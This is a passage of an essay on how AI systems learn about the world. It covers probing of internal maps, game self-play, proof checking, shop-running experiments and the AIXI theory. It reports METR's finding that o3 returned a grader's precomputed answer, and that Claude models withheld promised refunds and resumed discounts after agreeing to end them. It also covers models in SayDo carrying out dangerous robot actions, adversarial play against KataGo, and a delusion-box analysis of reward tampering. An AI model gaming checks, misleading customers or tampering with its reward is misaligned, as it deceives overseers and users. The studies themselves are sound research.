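| Places in the US | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.83 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 0.16 | 86% |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.45 | 54% |

The map of the world passes this check, unlike the map of New York. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that large enough models might form detailed maps of single cities, but borough names and street numbers could account for their New York scores.

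Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the possibility that the geography was in the probe rather than in Llama-2. If the model had only a yes-or-no marker for each country, a probe could learn the latitude that goes with each marker and put every Portuguese town in the middle of Portugal. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out, then had the probes place that country's towns. On a scale where random guessing gives an error of 0.5, the error for the largest model rose from 0.071 to 0.164. The probes tended to put a missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the map is in the model, since markers for larger regions could produce a similar result.

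Garg also rechecked a claim by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark that language models represent whether a statement is true. A probe trained on statements comparing numbers was 97% accurate on statements about Spanish words and their English translations. A classifier that used only the wording scored 49%, about chance. The model must represent something that true statements on both topics share, though this could be agreement with what people usually write.

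### The impossible map of Manhattan

A study of taxi routes seemed to show that good predictions can be misleading. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a series of turns. The most accurate model, trained on random routes, chose legal turns 99% of the time. They then tried to draw the street map that its routes implied. They used real streets wherever these could explain a route, but the map still contained streets that ran in physically impossible directions. When they forced the taxi off the route the model chose three-quarters of the time, the model's directions got much worse. They concluded that it had not recovered the map of the city.

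Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the same model's activations and reached a different conclusion. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of the intersections tested. Given an intersection and a legal turn, a probe found the correct next intersection 89.2% of the time. To test whether the model used this map, they edited the activations to change the taxi's encoded position to a different intersection, one turn away from the destination. For 94.0% of the intersections they could test, the model chose the correct turn from the new intersection in more than half of the trials. They also found that the model represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this representation, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations.

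The impossible streets appeared because the model lost track of its position. It stores more than 4,500 intersections in a space with too few dimensions to keep them all separate, so the activation for one intersection partly resembles the activations for others. On long rides, while the destination is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for another intersection can become the stronger one. The model then chooses a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. A driver with an accurate map can make the same mistake if she thinks she is one block north of where she is. In a test with long rides, 91.5% stayed on real streets, and this rose to 97.3% when Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position throughout.

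This corrects the earlier conclusion only for the model trained on random walks. Another model of the same size learned from routes close to the shortest path, and its activations reliably identified only 17.1% of intersections. A smaller model trained on exact shortest paths reached 12.7%. Both models failed almost every trial with forced detours. Efficient routes probably leave out too much of the city. Text is selective too. People write about train crashes more than about trains that arrive, and they seldom mention that a dropped cup fell downwards. A model trained on text might therefore represent what people write about accurately but what they take for granted poorly.

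### Orbits without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts the motion of planets has discovered the law behind it. Kepler described the shape of planetary orbits, and Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. The researchers trained a model on sequences of planetary positions until it predicted trajectories accurately. They then trained it a little further on examples of the gravitational force at points along an orbit and tested how it generalised. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, whereas a model that represented orbits using Newton's law should have needed only a few examples to predict them correctly.

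Astronomers predicted the positions of planets for centuries before anyone had the right theory of gravity, so it shouldn't be surprising that a model can do the same. But a wrong law would matter as soon as someone used the model for a new purpose, such as planning a spacecraft's path. The taxi model is a reason to be careful with the result, because here too researchers inferred what is inside a model from its output.

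Neither experiment used ordinary text, which contains explanations as well as observations. A language model doesn't have to infer the law of gravity from lists of positions, because textbooks state it. This makes the law much easier to learn, although a model that can recite it may still fail to apply it.

### Smells, textures and movements

Text might be a worse source for what things feel like than for where they are. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this with about 4,400 words that large groups of people had already rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured qualities not directly about the senses or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is. Six measured how strongly people experience it through a particular sense, including touch, taste and smell, and five measured how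 much they experience it by moving a particular part of the body. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions to four language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI and PaLM and Gemini from Google.

Xu and colleagues then compared each of the four models with individual people on each scale. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for features unrelated to the senses or movement, they found no evidence that the model agreed with people less than people agree with each other. The same was true of only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and all six of these were for GPT-4. They suggest that people may describe movements less often than sights and sounds, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

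Xu and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and PaLM with Gemini. The first model in each pair learned from text alone, and the second also learned from images. The models trained on images agreed better with people's ratings, mainly on scales related to vision. How closely a scale was related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and about 26% between the Google models. Ratings of touch improved too, perhaps because textures such as roughness are often visible. The pattern suggests that images help, but it can't show how much of the improvement they caused, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways too and the companies have published few details.

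Later work found a similar gap for abstract words. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated, with 21 language models, experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for a concept, and found a large and consistent gap between the models' answers and people's. However, a search inside Google's Gemma models found some features related to the kinds of experience in which people ground such concepts. As with the taxi model, some of what seems to be missing from the output is present inside the model.

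These studies measure how closely a model's answers resemble human ones, not how capable the model is. A model that misjudges how strongly people associate "shrug" with their shoulders may still write excellent software, though the weakness would matter more if it were writing exercises for a physiotherapist's patients. All four models that Xu and colleagues tested are also old by 2026 standards, so their scores are a poor guide to how much a system can learn from text.

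Text contains a good deal of information about colour, even though colour is a sensory subject. Li and colleagues mention earlier work that found that the arrangement of colour words inside a language model resembles the arrangement of colours in human perception. Karkada and colleagues note that models trained only on text represent hues as a colour wheel. Such a wheel places orange between red and yellow, but it doesn't supply the experience of seeing orange, which Chalmers thinks a system without senses could not fully grasp.

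### Learning without sight or hearing

People who have been blind from birth also learn about colour from others. Xu and colleagues cite several studies in which such people represented and responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. Conversation can teach them facts such as "bananas are yellow", and also enough about why things have the colours they do to make inferences. They can work out that two ripe bananas are probably the same colour but two parked cars may not be, because a banana's colour depends on its ripeness, while buyers choose the colour of their cars.

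A blind person, unlike a text-only system, still has other senses. Xu and colleagues point out that touch and internal sensations carry some of the same information as sight. A child who can't see a ball can still feel that it is round and hear where it rolls.

Some deaf-blind children have learned language with even fewer senses. Laura Bridgman lost her sight and hearing, and most of her smell and taste, to scarlet fever at age two. In 1837 she entered a school in Boston, where Samuel Gridley Howe pasted labels with raised letters onto spoons, keys and other objects. She felt each object and its label together until she connected them, and later learned to read and to converse by spelling words into another person's hand. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language in a similar way and graduated from college in 1904.

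Bridgman and Keller both learned a great deal about things they could neither see nor hear, which suggests that no single sense is necessary for that kind of knowledge. Their cases don't show that a person could learn without any senses. Bridgman's lessons began with a spoon in her hand, and both women had seen and heard as infants. A text-only model starts without any experience of touch, sight or hearing.

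A system trained only on text makes up for its lack of direct experience with an enormous amount of training text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the training text of GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model. Text can replace a good deal of experience, but so far this has taken far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

### Second-hand contact

A model trained only on fixed text is connected to the world only through that text, which ultimately comes from people who could sense the world and act in it. Llama-2 can place Lisbon on the Atlantic coast because sailors, surveyors and residents had been there and wrote about it.

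A map inside a model can't by itself connect the model to the world. Tolkien's novels describe journeys across Middle-earth in detail, and a model trained on enough writing about them could form a map of Middle-earth that a probe might read as accurately as a map of Portugal. Only the map of Portugal is connected to a real place, because some of the people who wrote about Portugal had been there.

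The experiments therefore show that a system can learn much about the world without first-hand contact with it. The evidence is clearest for geography and more doubtful for smell and movement. Every model that learned real geography did so from the writing of people who had first-hand contact with the world, so the experiments don't show that a system could learn these things without any contact at all, even through other people.

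## How feedback builds capability in closed and open worlds

A text-only model learns from what happened to other people. Feedback lets a system learn from its own attempts, by using the result of each action to change how it acts next time. Someone who can see where her darts land might improve in an afternoon, but if she threw blindfolded for a year and nobody told her where they landed, she would hardly improve, however many books about darts she had read.

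The physical world limits how fast feedback arrives. A farmer who compares two ways of planting wheat gets one result a year, and it may be due to the weather. In a closed world, where the rules are fully specified, a computer can calculate the outcome itself, without error and millions of times a day.

### Superhuman play from the rules alone

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, is the classic example of learning from feedback in a closed world. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) describe it in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*. They gave the program the rules of each game, but no human games or advice about strategy. It began by playing random moves against itself.

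For each position, AlphaZero's neural network outputs a probability *p* for every legal move and an estimate *v* of the final result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search then tries out promising moves on an internal board, which usually yields better move probabilities, π, than the network's first guess. The game continues in this way until it ends with a result *z*. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's numbers from growing too large, training adjusts the network to reduce

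(*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ π log *p*.

The first part penalises inaccurate predictions. If the network predicted 0.6 and lost, its error is 2.56, whereas a prediction of −0.8 would have given an error of only 0.04. The second part moves the network's first guess towards what the search found, so the next search starts from a better guess.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. The four hours are a little misleading as a measure of practice, because the program played 44 million games against itself in nine hours of training. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play that many.

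AlphaZero never saw a physical chessboard, and this didn't weaken its play. Whether a position is checkmate depends only on the rules and where the pieces are, so a machine that applies the rules correctly can replace physical games as a source of feedback.

### Losing to strange play

Self-play corrects only the mistakes that come up during self-play. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned much as AlphaZero did, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, and its training used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

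The attacking program won by luring KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding it, rather than by playing good Go. KataGo kept treating the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. KataGo had probably seldom met such rings in training. Its opponent there was a copy of itself with the same blind spot, so neither side learned to exploit it.

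In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three repaired versions of KataGo. KataGo's developers had made the first by adding positions with such rings to its training. The researchers made the second by training KataGo against one attacker after another, and the third by using a different kind of neural network. They then trained new attackers, which won 91% of games against the first version, 81% against the second and 78% against the third. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

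KataGo remains superhuman against ordinary opponents, but these defeats show that even perfect feedback can't correct a system's mistakes if the system never tries the actions that would reveal them.

### Checkers for proofs and programs

Proofs can provide the same kind of feedback as finished games. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. Its kernel, a small piece of code, uses logical axioms to check that a proof has no gaps, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* describes an early system that learned from such checks. A language model searched for proofs, Lean accepted or rejected them, and each new proof became training material for the next round. The method solved 41.2% of a set of competition-style problems, compared with 29.3% for the best earlier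 system. OpenAI chose formal mathematics partly because, as in a game, a machine can decide whether an attempt has succeeded.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applied AlphaZero's method to Lean on a much larger scale. In July 2024, AlphaProof and a companion program for geometry scored 28 out of 42 points on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and AlphaProof took up to three days on some of them, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

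In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the system also sets its own problems. A single language model invents small programming puzzles and solves them. It must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right. If the model solves a puzzle in a fraction *r* of its attempts, it earns a reward of 1 − *r* for inventing it, or nothing if *r* is 0. A puzzle it solves one time in four earns 0.75, while trivial and impossible puzzles earn nothing.

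The resulting models did better overall on mathematics and coding tests than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. But the title exaggerates a little, because the system began as a language model already trained on human text and code, whereas AlphaZero began with only the rules.

### Mathematics in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems were producing research mathematics faster than mathematicians could read it. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and special cases for another 27%. Of the 372, 42% came with complete Lean proofs, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched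 the original problems.

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's first withdrawals came within two days of the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he worries most about the results without Lean proofs, which are more than half of the total.

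*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) gives some evidence of how often unchecked proofs go wrong. It describes an AI reviewing tool, OSVerify, that found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. This fits Sutherland's expectation, although eleven preprints are a small sample.

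A much longer proof was checked far more quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a full written proof. A day later, the organisation that develops Lean and a group that works on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used several independent checkers. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

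These results built on human mathematics, whereas AlphaZero's play came from rules alone. Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove a related theorem in an easier field. *FT* (2026), 72news.ru's summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Ana Caraiani, a mathematician at Imperial College London, called the result largely a victory for human mathematics because it relies on structures that people created. The systems combine what people have written with a checker that can reject their mistakes, so we can't tell from their success how far either would have got alone.

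### What a proof checker can't check

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file. But as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* points out, Lean can't confirm that this statement matches the famous problem. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Mathlib already contained a statement to compare it with. Many other problems have no standard statement in Lean, and people often make mistakes when they write one. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorem statements that people translated into Lean by hand and reviewed. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations.

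Nor does a valid Lean proof show that the written proof beside it is valid. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. Suppose someone claims that

*x*<sup>3</sup> − *x*<sup>2</sup> − *x* + 1

is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and offers a proof that factors it as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)<sup>2</sup>. The claim is true, but the factoring is wrong. At *x* = 0, it gives −1 when the answer should be 1. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model silently corrected the mistake, using (*x* − 1)<sup>2</sup>(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result.

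Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, but the corresponding Lean result uses five and so proves less. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

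More checking by Lean can't settle one dispute about a physics proof, because the dispute is about what the problem asks. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a rigorous mathematical object. A committee of five physicists compared the Lean version with the problem and declared itself satisfied on 10 November, though it said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, as Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports. OpenAI had suggested that the result answers half of the official prize problem. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that it doesn't. Under the official description, a proof that some limiting theory exists doesn't count unless it also establishes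 certain properties of that theory, and Woit says OpenAI's proof doesn't establish them.

### Whether Go has a territory

The writer Venkatesh Rao argues in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* that success in Go is no evidence that "superintelligence" is even a coherent idea. He says Go is a closed world with no distinction between map and territory. The board is all there is, so a player never has to check its picture of the board against anything outside it. Rao thinks people see a program look further ahead than they can in Go, then imagine a general intelligence that does the same in everything. He adds that a printed bus timetable arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead, so by that standard it would be smarter than anyone who can't memorise it.

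The comparison of AlphaZero to a bus timetable is weak because a timetable lists the same buses even when a road closes, whereas AlphaZero can choose good moves in positions that nobody has reached before. Rao is right, however, that skill at Go implies little about skill at anything else. AlphaZero had to train from scratch for each game, and none of that training would help it with a task like booking travel.

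His claim about the map also needs qualifying. The board may need no map, but a player has one in its estimate of who is winning. KataGo's estimate was wrong about the ring of stones, which was captured. But Go has no gap between the rules a program trains on and the game people want it to win.

Mathematics has that gap, as the Yang–Mills dispute shows, and so does software. A program can pass every test its developers wrote and still charge a customer twice when she reloads the page. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a worse case in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. OpenAI's model o3, asked to make a program run faster, found the correct answer that the grading code had already computed and returned it instead of computing it.

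As Rao has identified, automatic feedback is available only for what someone has specified. That still covers a lot. A system that can prove theorems in algebra, geometry and logic and also write working software solves many kinds of problems, which is what capability means here. Rao's deeper objection is that words like "intelligence" have no clear meaning unless there is something it is like to be the system. That would make experience a requirement, but defining intelligence as capability leaves experience out. And Rao himself allows that there may be something it is like to be AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, because playing against itself gave it a limited kind of world.

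Formal domains are real enough to ground a system that learns in them. People chose the rules of Go, but those rules determine which player can force a win from a given position, regardless of how confident either player is. A system with a checker can discover its mistakes about such a domain. This grounds the system only in that domain, so one with a flawless proof checker would still need some source of information about Lima to know today's weather there.

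### Rewards from the open world

In an open world, nobody has written down all the rules, and outcomes may be slow, costly or ambiguous. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of the field of reinforcement learning, still think AI must learn there. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human data will not suffice, because it is running short in fields such as mathematics and coding and can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. They note that AlphaProof started with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker.

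Silver and Sutton also worry about errors that everyone shares. A system that learned to reason by imitating people from thousands of years ago might attribute physical events to spirits. It could discover that this was wrong only by making predictions and observing the results. Similarly, raters who reward a cake recipe because it reads well may be mistaken, and someone who eats the cake has better evidence. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to come from consequences in the world, such as exam results or a user's heart rate.

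This is a strong argument that imitation limits how capable a system can become, but a much weaker one that learning from experience will work equally well everywhere. A proof checker accepts only valid proofs, but a user's heart rate can fall because she is fitter or because she has stopped exercising. A system rewarded only for lowering that number gets the same reward in both cases.

#### Running a shop

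Anthropic and the company Andon Labs tested a version of Claude in a small open world, a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office that it ran for about a month (*Project Vend*, 2025). Claude searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. It found unusual products when customers asked for them, but its funds fell from about $1,000 to under $800. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid.

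Claude also gave discounts to Anthropic's employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When one employee questioned the discounts, Claude agreed and announced that they would end, but within days it was offering them again. Its underlying network didn't change during the experiment, so it could learn only through its notes and recent messages. A shopkeeper can also learn much less from a falling bank balance than a theorem prover can from a rejected proof, because any of many decisions may have caused the fall.

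In a second phase, reported in December 2025, newer models with better records of costs and customers mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to fixed procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Customers could still talk the system into bad decisions. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until someone pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a similar machine in their newsroom to give goods away, and it ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

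Such feedback is easier to get in a simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs an imaginary vending machine for a year, starting with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro's $5,500, and later models may well have passed both. Opus did well partly because it promised customers refunds and didn't pay them. A real shop that did this might lose customers. A system can learn about such consequences from a simulation only if the designers included them.

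#### From chat to robot control

Someone in a laboratory might be asked to pour two stock bottles together. If one contains bleach and the other hydrochloric acid, the mixture will release chlorine gas. *SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six models on eleven tasks of this kind, in which something in the scene makes a harmless-sounding instruction dangerous. Each model received every task in six forms, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to controlling a simulated robot arm one command at a time, with camera images. The information that revealed the danger was available in every form, and the only safe response was to decline and tell someone.

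Models took the dangerous action in 14% of trials in chat and in 47% when they controlled the arm. The increase came from the three models whose weights are public. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%. OpenAI's two models stayed at or below 10% in all six forms, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranged from 11% to 31% with no clear trend.

In 73% of the unsafe trials, the model mentioned the danger before it acted, so ignorance doesn't explain most of the failures. DeepSeek's model noted that bleach and acid would release chlorine gas, but it decided to report this afterwards and went ahead with pouring. In nine trials out of ten on another task, it found that a sample was a Salmonella culture and declined to put it in a fridge meant for chemicals, then complied when the operator told it that the fridge was fine.

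The format made a large difference even for simple household hazards. Models put a knife in a child's toy box in 4 of 240 trials when asked for a single answer, but in 69 of 120 when they worked step by step and saw the result of each command. A correct answer in chat may show that a model has learned about a hazard from text, but it is poor evidence of what the model will do with a robot. Alt suggests that safety training covers conversations far better than control loops, but he couldn't test this explanation because he could observe the models only from outside.

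The three models without an increase show that robot control doesn't inevitably make a system less safe. OpenAI's models were also overcautious, leaving 20% and 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when they worked step by step. The study covers only eleven tasks and one simulated arm, and a language model judged the single answers, so the percentages for individual models are rough. But the difference for DeepSeek's model, which had seemed as safe as OpenAI's models in chat, is too large to dismiss.

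## Ideal agents that stand outside the world they model

A proof checker and a shop's bank balance are very different, but both give a system a signal after it acts. Universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory that Marcus Hutter began in 2000, models only the actions and the signals that follow them. Its ideal agent has no body, runs on no hardware and takes up no space in the world it acts on. The theory therefore defines exactly what it means for an agent to be capable without having a place in the world.

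### A score for any agent

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, such as "warm, 1.0", and the agent replies with an action, such as "left". The agent, π, is a rule that turns the history of these signals into probabilities for its next action. The environment, μ, is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next observation and reward. Legg and Hutter define an agent's universal intelligence as

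Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> *V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>.

*V*<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *K*(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and an 11-bit one has 1/2,048.

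The weights build in Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2*k*<sup>4</sup> − 20*k*<sup>3</sup> + 70*k*<sup>2</sup> − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The objection has some force, because a hospital choosing an AI system cares how well it works in hospitals, regardless of how long a program is needed to describe a hospital.

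The sum favours agents that do well in many environments, so IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low. Legg and Hutter argue that a program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation would score higher, since almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

### Whether the score belongs to the agent

Suppose there are only two environments, X and Y. Agent A earns a reward of 1 in X and nothing in Y, while agent B earns 0.5 in each. If X has a weight of 1/2 and Y a weight of 1/4, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375. Swapping the weights reverses the ranking:

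| Weight of X | Weight of Y | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

A's score halved even though A did not change. The weights can shift because the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, just as a recipe is shorter in a language that has a word for "simmer". Legg and Hutter admit that a different reference computer can change which of two agents ranks higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple reference computers, but know of no elegant way to remove it.

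So even in this theory, intelligence is a relation between an agent and a weighted set of possible environments, and the actual world has no special place among them. An agent that has never been run still has a score, because *V* is the reward it would receive if it were run.

Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context. They describe three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto eventually reaches a museum in Manhattan, because the regular street grid limits how lost he can get. Notto has directions in a notebook and gets there easily. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. Their abilities differ because of notebooks and streets, so Barack and Jaegle conclude that these are part of the intelligent system. They read Legg and Hutter's measure as a score on one particular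 task, maximising a specific weighted sum.

They also raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide isn't part of the plant, so why should Otto's streets be part of what is intelligent? They answer that we should leave out whatever an agent needs for every kind of task, such as oxygen, and include what it needs only for particular kinds, such as a street grid for navigation. They concede that this test won't settle every case.

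The test doesn't seem to answer the objection. A key opens only certain locks, yet we say the key opens the door, not that the key and lock do. We can accept that Otto's performance depends on Manhattan and still call the ability his. In any case, Barack and Jaegle allow the environment to be simulated, so their view would not require an intelligent system to have contact with the real world.

### The best possible agent

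The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant give the formula for its action at step *k*:

*a*<sub>k</sub> = arg max<sub>aₖ</sub> Σ<sub>oₖrₖ</sub> … max<sub>aₘ</sub> Σ<sub>oₘrₘ</sub> [*r*<sub>k</sub> + … + *r*<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q</sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

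The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each *q* is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with exactly the observations, *o*, and rewards, *r*, of one possible history. The square brackets contain the rewards from now until the final step, *m*. The alternating sums average over what the environment might send, and the maxima represent AIXI choosing the best action at each later step. "Arg max" selects the action that gives the highest result.

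*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) explains that AIXI learns by discarding every program that its observations contradict. Suppose two programs remain, one 3 bits long and the other 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the shorter one as four times as likely. The shorter program gives a reward of 1 for pressing the left button and 0 for pressing the right, and the longer program reverses these rewards. AIXI presses the left button, with an expected reward of 0.8. If it receives nothing, it discards the shorter program and presses the right button from then on.

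Legg and Hutter report a proof that AIXI approaches the best possible performance in every environment where a general agent can do so at all. Since AIXI's definition contains no contradiction, it is logically possible for an agent to be supremely capable without having a body or being part of any world. But AIXI still receives an observation and a reward at every step, and without them it would have no reason to switch from one action to another.

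AIXI is uncomputable because finding the shortest program that produces a given output requires running all the shorter programs, some of which never stop, and there is no general way to tell which ones. Legg and Hutter add that calculating the expected rewards would be infeasible even without this obstacle. Their universal intelligence measure has the same problem, so a practical test can only approximate it, as Legg and Veness (2011) did in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes algorithms that come closer to the ideal with more computing power and data, but says they are still impractical.

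### What AIXI can't know about itself

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because nothing that happens in the environment can overwrite its rule for choosing actions. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI, so none of these environments contains AIXI. It could learn that a falling hammer will smash a computer, but not that the same computer is calculating this prediction.

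*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) shows that AIXI can in a sense represent its own destruction, though people often conclude that it can't. In AIXI's model, the probabilities of the possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If "warm" has a probability of 0.6 and "cold" has 0.3, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the chance that no observation will ever come again. They prove that a reward-maximising agent treats this kind of death exactly like a state that gives a reward of 0 for ever.

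For a similar agent that already knows its environment, death counts as a reward of 0. If its rewards while alive lie between 0 and 1, it avoids actions that mean certain death, because living brings more than 0. If we subtract 1 from each of those rewards, the same agent seeks death, because 0 is now the best it can get. This is odd because subtracting the same amount from every reward normally makes no difference to what an agent does.

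AIXI also grows more confident that it will survive, whatever the true danger. Suppose it starts out undecided between a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step, so it puts its risk at 5% per step. The chance of surviving 20 steps in the dangerous world is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.12. If AIXI survives them, it will favour the safe world and put its risk at about 1.1%, even though the true risk may be 10%. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk tends towards zero along the path it follows, although it may still expect other actions to kill it.

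AIXI can therefore represent the end of its observations, but not damage to its reasoning. An electrical fault might make a real machine choose badly from tomorrow on. AIXI's formula cannot express this, because it assumes the agent will choose the best action at every later step.

### The delusion box

A real machine's reward also travels along some wire that the machine might be able to reach. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) represents this possibility with a delusion box, a device between the environment and the agent that can replace whatever the environment sends. The agent writes the program that the box runs, so unlike a brain in a vat, it can be deceived without an outside deceiver.

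Suppose an agent that maximises reward has explored its surroundings and believes with probability *P* that it has such a box. It can set the box to report a reward of 1 at every step. If the box exists, this earns the maximum, so using the box is worth at least *P* per step. If the agent ignores the box, it earns some average reward *r* in worlds that have one and at most 1 in worlds that don't. Ignoring the box is therefore worth at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will use the box at the latest when

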